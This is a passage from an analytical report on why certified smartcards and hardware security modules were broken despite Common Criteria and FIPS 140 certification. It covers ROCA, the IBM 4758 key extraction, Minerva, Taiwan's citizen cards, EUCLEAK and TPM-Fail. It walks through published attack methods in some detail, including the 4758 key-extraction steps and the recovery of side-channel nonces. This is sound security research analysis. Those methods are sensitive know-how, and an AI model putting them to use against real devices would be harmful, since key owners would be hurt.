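The same reports can support a different explanation, that ROCA is a case of scope exclusion. BSI wrote in 2017 that it had not rated the strength of the cryptographic algorithms, and it cited a clause of the German law that governs its work. It worded the exclusion more broadly in the report's summary, where it wrote that the vulnerability assessment includes no rating for algorithms suitable for encryption "and their implementation". This explanation holds if Infineon's prime search counts as a cryptographic algorithm, because BSI had then told buyers that it had not rated the search.

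Taken literally, the broader wording excludes too much. The same report says the RSA library protects against power analysis and induced faults. Both protections are features of the implementation, so BSI can't have meant to exclude them from its certificate.

Despite the disclaimer, BSI did rate the cryptography to some extent. It warned that functions with a security level below 100 bits could no longer be considered secure without taking into account how a customer used them, and it referred buyers to a table showing which functions were above that level. A security level of 100 bits means that the best attack takes about 2^100 steps. A 2048-bit key with the ROCA flaw falls far short of that. Breaking one takes at most 141 years on a single 2.6-gigahertz core, which is about 2^63 clock cycles, and each step of an attack usually takes many cycles.

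By 2020 the table had entries for key generation. BSI rated one of the newer library's two prime-generating routines above 100 bits and marked the other "Not rated by BSI". The disclaimer about algorithm strength is the same in the 2017 and 2020 reports, so it evidently did not prevent BSI from rating key generation. The ratings did not depend on key length alone. AES, the standard symmetric cipher, is rated above 100 bits by itself but below 100 in a simple mode called ECB, which reveals patterns in the data however long the key is. BSI was therefore willing to lower a rating because of a known weakness, but in 2012 and 2015 nobody had published Infineon's method or a weakness in it.

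The disclaimer weakens any claim that BSI guaranteed the strength of the keys, but Infineon had expressly included key generation in the target of evaluation, and the disclaimer does not remove it.

### Whether the evaluators should have found it anyway

The M7892 also had to pass AVA_VAN.5, the most demanding vulnerability analysis, which comes with EAL6. In 2017 BSI reported that the penetration testers had considered all the chip's security functions. Key generation has failed completely if a stranger can compute the private key from the public key. If AVA_VAN.5 applied to key generation, the chip broke a stated requirement and the evaluators missed it.

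How badly they missed it depends on how hard the attack was to find, and the general scoring method gives very different results depending on how long the attack takes. Suppose an expert (6 points) works from public information (0) with a few sample cards (1) and ordinary computers (0). If the expert needs more than six months, time adds 19 points for a total of 26, which is beyond high attack potential, and the chip passes with a residual vulnerability. If two months are enough, time adds 7 for a total of 14, and the chip fails. The Masaryk team had the idea of comparing keys in 2014 and a working attack in January 2017, while Bernstein and Lange needed only a few days once they knew there was something to find. The laboratory would have used the separate smartcard tables, so these totals are only illustrative.

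Evaluators had an advantage over both teams if they could read the source code, where the fixed number 65537 would have been visible. Nemec and colleagues write that the library "is provided only as object files", meaning compiled code, even for certification, and they cite BSI's 2015 report. They may have misunderstood, because in the 2017 report the phrase "object code" appears in a list of what Infineon delivers to its customers. The same report records a pass on every EAL6 requirement, and from EAL4 upwards the requirements include giving evaluators the source code. The laboratory that evaluated the chip therefore probably saw how the library chose its primes.

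Laboratories that evaluated cards built on the chip were in a weaker position. They could rely on the chip's certificate, and the library reached their customers in compiled form, so they had little chance of noticing any gap in the chip's requirements. sec-certs connects the 2015 certificate with those of 20 other products, including German health insurance cards, electronic passports certified in South Korea, and a card for the tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours. These products did not all necessarily generate RSA keys with Infineon's library.

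Whether the specification had a gap or the evaluation was weak depends largely on how one classifies the prime search. The Common Criteria methodology excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms from the vulnerability analysis. One can equally see the prime search as an algorithm in its own right, which the evaluators only had to compare with Infineon's design, or as Infineon's way of implementing RSA, in which case the exclusion does not apply and AVA_VAN.5 does. Infineon's method was confidential, so if the exclusion did apply, no independent person ever judged whether the method was sound.

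The laboratory's confidential evaluation technical report would settle most of this. It should show whether the evaluators examined how the library chose primes, whether anybody estimated the entropy, and whether they dismissed the question as one about algorithms. Infineon carried the design over from an earlier certificate, so the report from around 2012 would probably be more informative than the one from 2015.

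Based on the public documents, a specification gap is the most likely main cause, though not by a wide margin. The standard form did not require unpredictable keys, and the one filled-in version described above would allow the flaw. Weak evaluation is also a serious possibility, because an expert with the source code had a fair chance of asking why every remainder was a power of the same number. Scope exclusion is the least likely of the three explanations for this chip.

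### The discoverers' own explanation

The Masaryk researchers come to a similar conclusion. In *From ROCA (Fun & troubles with RSA keypairs) to improved security certification*, a set of slides, Matyáš, one of the discoverers, divides key generation into steps much as the table above does. He writes that certification appears to cover the random number generator and the use of the private key, but "does not seem to cover" how the device gets from random numbers to primes. He had no access to the laboratory's files either. He also lists "What is actually certified?" among the questions that the affected organisations struggled with.

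Nemec and colleagues put much of the blame on secrecy. Infineon kept its method confidential and the certification scheme allowed this, so the many cryptographers who might have recognised the flaw never saw the formula. They add that the scheme "rewards" vendors for secrecy, because an attack scores more points if the attacker needs information that is hard to get. In the two-month example above, the attack scored 14 points and the chip failed. If the evaluators had found the same flaw by reading the source code, and had counted that code as a closely guarded secret, the attack would have scored 11 more points, for a total of 25, and the chip would have passed. A careful laboratory would instead score the easier route through exported keys, but only if it realised that it existed.

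Secrecy is a persuasive explanation for the delay. It explains less about why the chip was certified, since the evaluators were probably among the few outsiders who could see the design. They seem to have lacked a rule for judging it. Openness would have helped by exposing the design to people who could judge it without such a rule.

Nemec and colleagues also want developers to follow existing standards without modification. Schubert defended Infineon, arguing that ROCA differed from the usual case of a company inventing its own cryptography because Infineon had correctly implemented an approach that looked sound at the time. He thought most people in its position would have done the same. Slow cards are a real problem, since users pull them out of the reader when nothing seems to happen. But Joye and Paillier had published a fast method for small devices in 2006, and the step that Infineon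 did differently ruined the keys. A requirement to use a published method, or to justify every departure from one, would have drawn attention to that step.

The scheme did not go that far afterwards. Matyáš reports that key generation now gets more scrutiny, and the separate ratings in BSI's 2020 table are consistent with that. But the newer library's method is still listed as "Proprietary".

### Random numbers from a key that anyone could read

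The documents do not settle the argument about ROCA. The gap is clearer in a case from FIPS 140, the other main certification system. *Practical State Recovery Attacks against Legacy RNG Implementations* (Cohney, Green and Heninger, 2018) examines products that used the ANSI X9.31 random number generator, which US authorities kept on the list of approved methods until January 2016.

The generator stores a secret key and a changing internal value. To produce a block of output, it does the following:

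1. Encrypt the current time with the key.
2. Combine the result with the internal value and encrypt again. This gives the output.
3. Combine the output with the result of step 1 and encrypt once more. This gives the next internal value.

The design is secure only if the key stays secret. An attacker who knows the key and sees one block of output can guess the time, repeat steps 1 and 3, and obtain the next internal value. After that, the attacker can predict the output, and any encryption keys the device makes from it, by guessing only the times. Cryptographers had pointed this out by 1998.

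The standard nevertheless did not specify how the key should be handled. Cohney and colleagues found no procedure for generating it in the FIPS 140-2 process of 2001 or in the 2005 update of the algorithm. They then searched the public validation documents of hundreds of products and found twelve products described as having a fixed key in their source code. Anyone who bought one of these products and reverse-engineered its software could read the key. The researchers did this with FortiGate gateways, which companies use to encrypt traffic between their sites, and then needed only seconds to recover the secrets protecting a connection.

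This case is better evidence for a specification gap than ROCA is, because the vendors had written the weakness into documents that the validators reviewed, and seeing it took no new mathematics. FIPS 140-2 did require vendors to protect secret keys from disclosure, and a key built into every copy of a program arguably breaks that rule. The products passed anyway, so laboratories evidently did not apply the general rule to this key. A higher validation level would have made little difference, since the levels mostly add physical protection, so the case is weak evidence about how well level 4 works.

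### Whether better requirements were possible

The main objection to fixing the problem with better requirements is that nobody can write down everything that "secure" means. Requirements tend to cover the attacks that people already know. Nemec and colleagues mention a rule associated with FIPS 140-2, which requires that, for a prime p, p − 1 and p + 1 each have a factor at least 101 bits long. The rule protects keys against certain older factoring methods, and it is one reason a developer might construct primes from parts instead of picking them at random. The people who wrote it had thought hard about the structure of primes, but they did not rule out the structure that Infineon used. A new rule against ROCA would presumably not prevent the next flaw either.

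The objection is right about complete specifications, but preventing ROCA would have needed a requirement on only one property, the unpredictability of the primes. According to Nemec and colleagues, every relevant standard already expected this property. BSI had a method for assessing the random numbers used to generate the primes, and requiring unpredictability of the resulting primes too would have been a modest step.

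The requirement would have needed careful wording, because a minimum entropy set at BSI's 100-bit threshold, or somewhat above it, would not have caught the flaw in the keys that mattered most. Each prime in one of Infineon's 2048-bit keys still had about 309 bits of entropy, three times the threshold. The keys were weak because their primes followed a pattern.

A better requirement would limit how much entropy a prime-generation method may lose compared with choosing a prime at random. Joye and Paillier's method loses about half a bit, while Infineon's lost 712 bits for a 2048-bit key. Even a limit of ten bits would allow the first and rule out the second, and setting it would not require foreseeing Coppersmith's method or any other attack.

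Such a limit is harder to check than to write, because no laboratory can measure hundreds of bits of entropy by collecting samples. The vendor would have to submit a mathematical argument about the design, and the evaluators would have to follow it. Simple statistical tests would still have helped, since a few dozen keys are enough to show the bias at 11 and 37.

Matyáš also mentions changing the standards so that a device can generate RSA keys verifiably from a seed, a random starting value. If a published procedure fixes every step after the seed, a laboratory can give the same seed to its own program and compare the keys. Any private shortcut would produce a mismatch, even if nobody knew how to attack it. The laboratory would still depend on the published procedure being sound, but any cryptographer could check it for flaws.

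## The view that the flaws lay outside what was certified

If attackers get in through a part that the vendor left out of the target of evaluation, the laboratory's verdict was correct and remains so after the break. Anyone who calls the product "certified but broken" is extending the verdict to parts that no laboratory examined. It is hard to defend the ROCA certificates this way, because Infineon included RSA key generation in its target of evaluation, but the defence is much stronger for some other well-known breaks.

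A vendor whose product has failed benefits from concluding that the flaw was outside what was certified, so this explanation is convincing only if the vendor published the exclusion before anyone found the flaw.

### The IBM 4758 and its banking software

The IBM 4758 was a circuit board, costing about $4,000, that plugged into a computer and kept encryption keys separate from the rest of the computer. Banks used it to protect the keys for their cash machines. NIST certified it in 1998 at level 4 of FIPS 140-1, an earlier version of the standard (*Certificate #35*). The person who led the software and formal modelling work on the device lists it, in Dartmouth's *FIPS 140-1 Validation Certificates*, as the first product to reach level 4 overall.

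The IBM 4758's physical protection was excellent. Richard Clayton and Mike Bond, who later attacked the device, described it on the University of Cambridge website *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*. A plastic sheet with four overlapping zigzag conducting tracks surrounds the electronics. Anyone who drills or scrapes through the sheet is likely to break a track, and the device then erases its keys. It also erases them if it gets too cold, because cold memory chips hold their contents for minutes after losing power. X-rays raise a similar problem, so the device has a sensor for them too. Clayton and Bond knew of no physical attack that worked.

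IBM divided the device's software into four layers and submitted only the lower two for validation at level 4 (*Security Policy*, 1998).

| Layer | Contents | FIPS 140-1 validation by 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Permanent start-up code | Level 4 |
| 1 | Replaceable start-up code, which controls what other software the device loads | Level 4 |
| 2 | Operating system | Level 3 |
| 3 | Application, such as IBM's banking software | None |

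The operating system has its own entry, NIST's *Certificate #121*, from November 2000. Customers could put their own application in the top layer, but banks used the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), which IBM supplied free.

IBM also offered a formal proof about the two lower layers, covering properties such as whether the device destroys its secrets before an attacker can reach them and whether only an authorised officer can replace the software. These properties are unrelated to which commands an application accepts once it is running.

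### How Clayton and Bond extracted the keys

Clayton and Bond, in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, attacked the device through CCA's ordinary commands, without tampering with the hardware. CCA held keys for DES, an older encryption method with 56-bit keys, and for triple DES (3DES), a stronger method whose keys consist of two DES keys, or halves. Programs on the bank's computer could have the device use a key but could not read it. To send a key to another machine, the device encrypted it with an "exporter" key. An attacker who knew an exporter key could therefore read any key the device would export.

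IBM had designed CCA so that no single employee could learn such a key. A new key arrived in parts, and a different security officer typed in each one. The device combined the parts with XOR, which flips the bits of one number wherever the other has a 1. No officer knew the finished key, but any officer could change it in a known way by typing in a different part. One person could also imitate the other officers by having the device generate the missing parts.

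The attack has an online stage, in which the attacker needs access to the device, and a search that the attacker runs elsewhere:

1. Have the device create a random data key. XOR it with every number from 0 to 16,383, which gives 16,384 related keys, and use each of them to encrypt a block of zeros. Record the results.
2. Pick one of those data keys. Have the device create a random exporter key with two identical halves, and make 16,384 related versions of it in the same way. Export the chosen data key under each version and record the results.
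3. From the same random exporter key, make one more version with two different halves, and export the bank's valuable keys under it.
4. Take the recorded results away and search for the keys.

The search is feasible because the attacker needs to find only one key in each set and can work out the rest from the known differences between them. DES has 2^56 possible keys, and Clayton and Bond's search machine, a programmable circuit board that cost $995, tried 33 million a second. At that rate, finding one particular key would have taken about 35 years on average. But the machine compared each trial with all 16,384 recorded results at once, so it had an even chance of finding one of the keys within 25.4 hours.

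The attacker needs two searches because CCA allowed exporter keys to encrypt only other keys, not data of the attacker's choosing. To recognise the right exporter key, the attacker has to know what it encrypted. The first search finds the data key that the exporter key encrypted, and the second uses that data key to find the exporter key.

Step 3 also needs different halves because CCA's specification did not allow a 3DES key to leave the device under an exporter key with identical halves. Such a key is weak because 3DES encrypts with the first half, decrypts with the second, and encrypts with the first again. If the halves are identical, two of these operations cancel out and leave plain DES, which is why the search in step 2 works. But CCA did not tie the halves of a key together, so an attacker could mix halves from two keys or XOR in a new part whose own halves differed. Clayton and Bond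 discovered the second method only when they carried out the attack, although Bond had already published the general weakness.

Bond's earlier, theoretical version of the attack needed three sessions at the device, with a week to a month of searching in between, which would have given the bank's auditors plenty of time to notice. The new version needed one session of ten to twenty minutes. In two complete trials in 2001, the searches took about 27 and 32 hours. The stolen keys could include one that lets a thief calculate customers' PINs from their account numbers alone.

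### What the 4758's validation was worth

IBM responded in November 2001 that the attack left the device's FIPS certification "unaffected", and Clayton and Bond agreed. According to the University of Cambridge site, they had not broken the validation because nobody had validated CCA. The exclusion was also public from the start, since the module name on the 1998 certificate ends with "Miniboot Layers 0 and 1", and Miniboot is IBM's name for the start-up code. By the test above, the 4758 is a real case of scope exclusion.

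Even so, a bank could easily have misunderstood what it was buying. In its security policy, IBM said it intended the 4758 to be a device that "retains secrets, despite any foreseeable physical or logical attack", and this was a logical attack. In a brochure, IBM offered CCA as software "that you can load into the FIPS 140-1 certified Coprocessor". The phrase is accurate, but a reader has to know a good deal about FIPS 140 to see that "certified" does not cover the software. According to the University of Cambridge site, "marketing spin" hid CCA's lack of validation.

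IBM had a sensible reason to validate the base separately from the applications. The same hardware could be used for banking, postage meters, or distributing films and music, and anyone who wrote an application for the validated base had to submit only the new software. However, IBM had not submitted its own banking application for validation by the time of the attack.

IBM also argued that the attack was infeasible in a realistic system, because a bank would not let an insider run arbitrary programs and carry off the results. This argument is weak, since the whole purpose of splitting keys among officers was to avoid having to trust any one insider. Arnold (2002), in *Re: Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a message from IBM to a security mailing list, added that nobody had reported a real attack of this kind, which is somewhat reassuring.

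It is not clear that validating CCA would have prevented the attack. While studying the attack, IBM found that CCA's code allowed a 3DES key to leave under an exporter key with identical halves, contrary to the specification. A laboratory that tested CCA against its specification would have had a good chance of catching this. But the other weaknesses were in the specification, which did not prevent the officer who checked a key from also altering it. IBM separated the two roles in version 2.41, released in February 2002. Widening the validation boundary to include CCA might therefore have left the keys just as easy to steal, with the failure classed as a gap in the specification instead of an exclusion from scope.

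### Minerva and the "fast" signature function

The second case concerns a smartcard, the Athena IDProtect, whose maker built it on a certified chip. Jančár, Sedláček and colleagues, in *Minerva*, recovered its private signing key by measuring how long the card took to sign. The card used ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves. For each signature it picked a fresh nonce, a secret number used once. The nonce k and the private key x are related by

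s = (h + x·r) / k (mod n)

where h is a hash (a short digest) of the message, r and s make up the signature, and n is a fixed public number. The attacker knows everything here except k and x, so learning k for a single signature is enough to calculate x.

The Athena card leaked only the length of the nonce k. To produce r, a device multiplies a point on the curve by k in a loop. On this card the loop ran once for each binary digit of k after the leading zeros, so a nonce with more leading zeros gave a slightly faster signature. About one 256-bit nonce in 32 starts with at least five zeros. A signature fast enough to have such a nonce is consistent with only about one private key in 32, so about 52 of these signatures would narrow the 2^256 possible keys to roughly one. A batch of 2,100 signatures contains about 66 of them. This count is rough because timing measurements are noisy, but it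 shows how a tiny leak can reveal a whole key. The attacker then calculates the key using lattice reduction, the family of methods that includes the LLL algorithm from the ROCA attack.

The researchers did need 2,100 signatures, but they used an ordinary card reader and a laptop, and the whole attack took about 30 minutes, according to their web page, CRoCS's *Minerva*. An attacker would need the card and the ability to make it sign, but no laboratory equipment.

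CRoCS traces the leak to version 00.03.11.05 of the Atmel Toolbox, a cryptographic library for the AT90SC chip. The library had a French Common Criteria certificate, DCSSI-CC-2009/11. Atmel offered its elliptic-curve functions in two versions, "secure" and "fast". A note to the security target warned that the fast ones had no protection against power analysis and "must not be used for secure data". Jančár and colleagues inferred that the Athena card used the fast version by mistake. They could not check the card's code, which is secret, but CRoCS reports that the vendor later confirmed the inference. CIRCL's public vulnerability record, *CVE-2019-15809*, also gives this as the cause.

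The argument that the flaw was out of scope is therefore strong for the chip library, because Atmel had named the dangerous function and told customers not to use it for secrets ten years before the disclosure. The exclusion is still strange. A fast function is harmless for checking signatures, which involves no secrets, but creating a signature always involves the private key, so it is hard to think of a safe use for a fast signing function. CRoCS says it has "no idea" why Atmel included one. Atmel's warning was also inconsistent, since the entry for fast signing refers readers to the note, but the note's list of affected functions omits the item number for signatures.

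A device can prevent this leak by adding n, or twice n, to the nonce so that every nonce has the same length. This does not change the signature, and Jančár and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible. The fast function may also have left out other protections that require more computation.

### The card's own certificates

The card had its own certificates, and the scope view explains some of them better than others. Its Common Criteria certificate was ANSSI-CC-2012/23, and CRoCS found that this evaluation explicitly excluded ECDSA from the security requirements. This is another scope exclusion, but a buyer who wanted the card for ECDSA signatures would have needed to know about it.

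For the FIPS 140-2 validation, by contrast, CRoCS reports that the vendors of the affected cards claimed resistance to side-channel attacks in their FIPS documents, but that the scheme did not require laboratories to test such claims. The vendors therefore cannot say that the attack was outside the scope of what they promised. The lack of a testing requirement, which is a specification gap, is the better explanation.

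The two Common Criteria certificates were compatible, and each may have been correct. The chip's evaluators could approve the library because its vendor had told card makers to avoid the fast functions, which made the card maker responsible for secure signing. The card's evaluators were supposed to check that the card maker had followed this warning. But ECDSA was outside the card's security requirements, so the signing function fell outside the evaluation and the evaluators had little reason to check it.

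The same ECDSA component is in several other cards and tokens. CRoCS lists the Valid IDflex V, the SafeNet eToken 4300 and the TecSec Armored Card as likely affected, although the researchers tested only the Athena card. Few owners can install a fix, because the fault is in firmware they cannot access.

### Taiwan's citizen cards

Bad randomness in Taiwan's citizen cards, which people use to file taxes and update car registrations online, produced the 184 weak keys mentioned earlier. In *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards*, Bernstein, Chang and colleagues (2013) found them among more than two million 1024-bit RSA keys in the government's public directory. At first, this looks like another case of a good chip in a badly built product. The government and the manufacturer advertised the cards as certified to FIPS 140 level 2, which is below the levels this report counts as highest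 assurance, but the case is a useful check on the scope argument.

The researchers first looked for keys that shared a prime. If two keys share a prime, computing their greatest common divisor reveals it, and dividing each key by that prime gives the other primes. A fast version of this method took 45 minutes on a desktop processor to find every such key in the collection.

One prime occurred in 46 different keys. In binary it is two ones followed almost entirely by zeros, as if the random number generator had produced no output and the card had taken the next prime. Another, in seven keys, was mostly the pattern 001 repeated. Bernstein and colleagues guessed that the cards sometimes filled a prime with a short repeating pattern, swapped the halves of each 32-bit word, set the first two bits to 1 and moved up to the next prime. They generated all 164 primes this procedure gives for patterns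 of one, three, five or seven bits, and used them to break 18 more keys. With longer patterns, they broke another four. They used Coppersmith's method for primes that matched a pattern except for a few wrong bits.

A well-designed card guards against a failing random number generator by testing the raw bits before using them and passing them through a function such as a cryptographic hash. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that these cards did neither. Standards such as FIPS 140 require these precautions, and a repeating 001 pattern is one of the easiest failures to detect.

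The keys alone don't show whether the chip maker or the card maker was responsible. If the chip's manuals told card makers to test and process the random bits, and the card's software didn't, the chip's evaluators may have done nothing wrong, as with the AT90SC. But according to Bernstein and colleagues, the certification covered both the hardware and the card's operating system, so the fault was within what was certified whichever of the two caused it. Since the standard also required the missing precautions, weak evaluation is the most likely explanation.

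### Who draws the boundary

The vendor proposes the boundary and has an incentive to make it small, because a smaller target of evaluation needs less evidence and gives the laboratory fewer opportunities to find a problem. Patel describes consultants who look for the smallest claim a laboratory can evaluate. He also describes boundaries that leave out the parts customers rely on, and adds that buyers rarely check.

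A vendor can also narrow an evaluation without removing any component, by assigning a security function to the product's environment. If the vendor states in the security target that a company directory will handle logins, the evaluators don't examine how users log in. Patel thinks each such step may be reasonable but that enough of them "hollow the evaluation out".

Assumptions about users can have the same effect. Janovsky and colleagues cite Shapiro's analysis of a version of Windows certified at EAL4. The evaluation assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, so a buyer can learn very little from the certificate about a computer on the open internet, where most attackers are strangers. The certificate was accurate because the documents stated this assumption, but few people would have guessed it from the words "Windows" and "EAL4".

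Vendors aren't entirely free to choose what gets certified. Their marketing departments often want to certify as much as possible, and certification bodies sometimes object to a narrow boundary. Patel found a published security target whose revision history says the vendor had "expanded the TOE boundary" in response to certifiers' comments (TOE is short for target of evaluation). The US also requires products to match a protection profile exactly, which leaves vendors less room to choose convenient claims.

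Defenders of certification reply, rightly, that every evaluation needs a boundary. A laboratory can't evaluate a chip together with every program that might later run on it, or a bank's security device together with the bank's staff. A vendor that drew the boundary too widely would have to supply design evidence for components that other companies made. The security target is also public, so a buyer can find out what the vendor left out.

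The Athena card is good evidence against relying too much on published exclusions. Its maker was a specialist company building a security product, and the library's vendor had published a warning about the exact function that caused the vulnerability. The maker apparently used the function anyway. A hospital or city council that buys finished cards is much less likely to find such a warning, since it would have to trace it from the card's documents to the chip's. Publishing an exclusion makes the certificate accurate, but it protects only buyers who find and understand the exclusion.

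Some exclusions are also much worse for buyers than others. A card maker using the AT90SC could stay within the evaluated part of the library, and use the product safely, by calling the secure signing function, which was somewhat slower. A bank that ran IBM's own banking software on the 4758 could not stay within the validated part, because every command it gave went through software that no laboratory had validated, and that software controlled whether the bank's keys could leave the device.

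## The view that evaluators missed flaws within their remit

Evaluators sometimes miss flaws that the requirements cover and that lie inside the evaluation boundary. For example, a vendor claims that a function will keep a key secret, the laboratory tests that function against a highly capable attacker, and the product passes even though such an attacker could extract the key. If dozens of later evaluations miss the same flaw, one evaluator's mistake is not enough to explain it. Critics conclude that even the strictest evaluations are less thorough than buyers assume.

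The best evidence for this view is *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024), an attack on Infineon chips that extracted signing keys from a YubiKey 5 by recording the electromagnetic emissions of the chip inside it. It is a clearer case than ROCA because the signature method, ECDSA, is public and sound, so nobody can argue that the weakness was in an algorithm the evaluators did not have to assess. The chip's EAL6+ certificate covered Infineon's elliptic-curve library, and side channels are a central concern of AVA_VAN.5, the strictest vulnerability analysis.

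### How the chip leaked its nonces

People use a YubiKey to log in to websites. For each account, the device creates an ECDSA key pair and gives the website the public key. At every login, the website sends a random challenge, and the device signs it with the private key. Anyone who extracts the private key can build a clone that logs in as the owner.

As in the Minerva attack, the target is the nonce k, the one-time secret from which anyone can compute the private key. To produce s, one half of the signature, the device has to divide by k (mod n). Dividing by k in this arithmetic means multiplying by its inverse, the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by k and divided by n. Infineon's library found the inverse with the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders. With n = 101 and k = 37, the divisions are:

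- 101 = 2 × 37 + 27
- 37 = 1 × 27 + 10
- 27 = 2 × 10 + 7
- 10 = 1 × 7 + 3
- 7 = 2 × 3 + 1
- 3 = 3 × 1 + 0

Keeping track of the quotients along the way gives the inverse, 71. (37 × 71 is 2627, one more than 26 × 101.) That took six divisions, but k = 50 would have taken only two, because 101 = 2 × 50 + 1. The running time therefore depends on the secret. With a 256-bit nonce there are around 140 divisions, and the time each one takes also depends on the numbers being divided.

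An attacker who knew the quotients 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 could work out k, and about half of them are enough. The first three give 2 + 1/(1 + 1/2), or 8/3, as an estimate of 101/k. Dividing 101 by 8/3 gives about 37.9, which leaves only a few candidates for k.

Infineon's chip leaked clues to the quotients rather than the quotients themselves. The time taken by part of each step grew with the number of extra binary digits one number had over the other, and in many steps the signal also showed whether an intermediate remainder was negative. Roche's program guessed the first four bits of the secret number, simulated the first few divisions, and discarded every guess that did not fit the recording. It then extended the surviving guesses four bits at a time until they were complete. On the YubiKey, this took fewer than 270 million simulated runs, which a computer can finish in a few minutes.

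### Why the mask did not help

Infineon had protected this step. Before inverting the nonce k, the chip multiplied it by a random number m, called a mask, to get k' = m·k (mod n). It then inverted k' and multiplied the result by m to get the inverse of k. The emissions therefore revealed k' rather than k. If m had been as long as the nonce, an attacker could have learned nothing about k from k'.

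But m was only 32 bits long and always odd, which leaves about two billion possibilities. An attacker can divide k' by each one and check the result against r, the other half of the signature. Pollard's kangaroo algorithm needs only around 65,000 steps, roughly the square root of the number of 32-bit masks. For the same reason, a 64-bit mask would also have been too short. Roche suggests that random numbers may take considerable resources to generate on such a chip, which would give its designers a reason to use a short mask.

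The mask counts against the evaluators. It indicates that Infineon's developers regarded the inversion as sensitive, and anyone reading the source code could have seen that the running time varied and that the mask was 32 bits long. The evaluators could have asked whether 32 bits were enough without doing new research. They may have assumed, however, that nobody could recover k', in which case the length of the mask would not have mattered.

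### From a practice card to a YubiKey

A YubiKey never outputs its private keys, so Roche could not compare its emissions with known nonces. He practised instead on the Feitian A22, a cheap programmable smartcard with a similar chip, on which he could load keys of his choosing. Since he knew the card's private key, he could calculate the nonce used in every signature.

He recorded 1,000 signatures in about seven hours and noticed that an operation near the end of each one varied in length. The number of steps looked typical of the Euclidean algorithm but did not match the nonces, so he suspected a mask. To check, he had the card verify signatures, which involves inverting the public number s. Infineon had left that inversion unmasked because it involves no secret, and its number of steps matched s exactly. He then tried every mask of up to 32 bits on ten of the recorded signatures. For eight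 of them, exactly one mask fitted.

For a long time Roche could not turn this into an attack. His slides for a hardware-security conference, *EUCLEAK* (2024), describe this stage as "No Key-Recovery Attack Was Found!" He abandoned the project in the summer of 2023 and resumed it early in 2024. His breakthrough was reconstructing how Infineon's code performed each division, which he did largely by sorting recordings by shape. The code used a variant of ordinary long division that he could not find in the literature, and an old Infineon patent had not helped. The attack worked on the Feitian card on 21 March 2024 and on a YubiKey 5Ci on 5 April.

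The YubiKey attack needed the following:

- **Equipment:** about €10,000 worth, including the computer. Roche used an oscilloscope that cost some €30,000 more, but is confident that a cheaper one would have been sufficient.
- **Access:** about five minutes to record 200 signatures. Roche estimates less than an hour in total, including opening the case, but he did not work out how to reseal it so that the owner would not notice.
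- **Computing time:** about 24 hours, nearly all of it sorting by hand. He thinks automation would bring this below one hour.

Roche selected the six recordings that were easiest to analyse and recovered the key from five of them. A thief would have to repeat the attack for every account, and would also need the owner's password wherever the YubiKey is only a second check. He advises owners to keep using affected devices because they still protect against fake login pages, a far more common threat.

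Repeating the attack was much easier than discovering it. Kondziela (2025) reports in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* that the security consultancy NCC Group reproduced the attack in two weeks, partly with equipment made in its own laboratory.

### About 80 evaluations in 14 years

Roche counts about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, from 2010 to 2024, of Infineon chips with the vulnerable code. There were also nearly 30 smaller updates to existing certificates. The evaluations of Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) were at AVA_VAN.4, which is below the top grade. TPMs account for about 15 of the 41 certificates in the oldest of the four chip families.

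A later set of slides, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025), lists 16 affected versions of the elliptic-curve library, so Infineon revised the library many times without fixing the inversion. One affected chip, the M7892 B11, also generated the weak RSA keys in ROCA. BSI issued certificates for it from 2012 to 2020, so the evaluators missed the flaw even after a notorious failure in another part of the chip's cryptography.

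The claim that every version was vulnerable is partly an inference. Roche carried out the full attack on two devices. On a newer chip, the Optiga Trust M, he saw the same leak but did not extract a key, and on a recent TPM he saw only a matching pattern. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied his suspicion, but it lengthened the mask to the full size of the nonce, which it would have had little reason to do if the newer chips were safe.

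Whether the flaw contradicted the certificates depends on how hard the attack was. Under the general scoring method, an expert (6 points) with specialised equipment (4), a few sample devices (1) and only public information (0) starts with 11 points. Work lasting more than six months adds 19 points for a total of 30, which is beyond high attack potential, so the chip passes, while two months of work adds 7 for a total of 18, and the chip fails AVA_VAN.5. Roche's project lasted more than two years but included long pauses, so either total is arguable. Smartcard chips have their own scoring rules, so these totals are only a rough guide.

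The evaluators should have needed less time than Roche because they could read the division method in the source code. Reconstructing it was the longest part of his project. A weakness in the evaluation is therefore the most likely explanation for EUCLEAK, although a laboratory could have found the leak, scored an attack on it as too difficult, and passed the chip within the rules.

### The Titan key and TPM-Fail

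Google's Titan Security Key does the same job as a YubiKey but used a chip from NXP, another large manufacturer. Roche (2025), in slides for a French cryptography meeting, describes how he and three colleagues extracted a key from it in 2021. The leak was in a different part of ECDSA, where the device multiplies a point on the curve by the nonce. NXP's software took the same time for every nonce, so a simple timing test would have found nothing. But it did not mask the nonce, and the chip's emissions varied slightly with the bits it was processing.

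The team could identify an average of about 27 of the nonce's 256 bits from each signature. They recorded 6,000 signatures in about six hours and kept the 156 in which enough known bits were adjacent. They computed the key with lattice reduction, the method used in Minerva. Processing the recordings took another six hours, and the final search took half an hour. The equipment cost about €12,000. The team also had to dissolve the chip's packaging with nitric acid.

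The EAL5+ certificate mentioned in the slides belongs to an NXP smartcard on which the team practised, not to the Titan's own chip, though the two chips are closely related and the attack worked on both. NXP's chip family was also old by then and had last been certified in 2015, so the case does not show that evaluators kept passing chips with the flaw, as they did with Infineon's.

TPM-Fail, which Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues disclosed in 2019, required no special equipment. They measured how long TPMs took to sign and found that nonces with leading zeros gave faster signatures, much as in Minerva. They recovered the key from an Intel firmware TPM after about 1,300 signatures, and from a separate STMicroelectronics TPM chip, certified at EAL4+, after fewer than 40,000. The researchers also recovered a server's key over a network by timing about 45,000 connections.

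EAL4+ counts among the highest levels only if the plus includes AVA_VAN.5, so TPM-Fail fits the critics' claim less closely than EUCLEAK does. But missing it is harder to excuse, because cryptographers have known since the 1990s that running time can reveal keys, and measuring it is the cheapest side-channel test. A laboratory that collected a few thousand signatures and compared the signing times with the nonces would have had a good chance of noticing the leak.

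### Why a competent laboratory might miss a flaw

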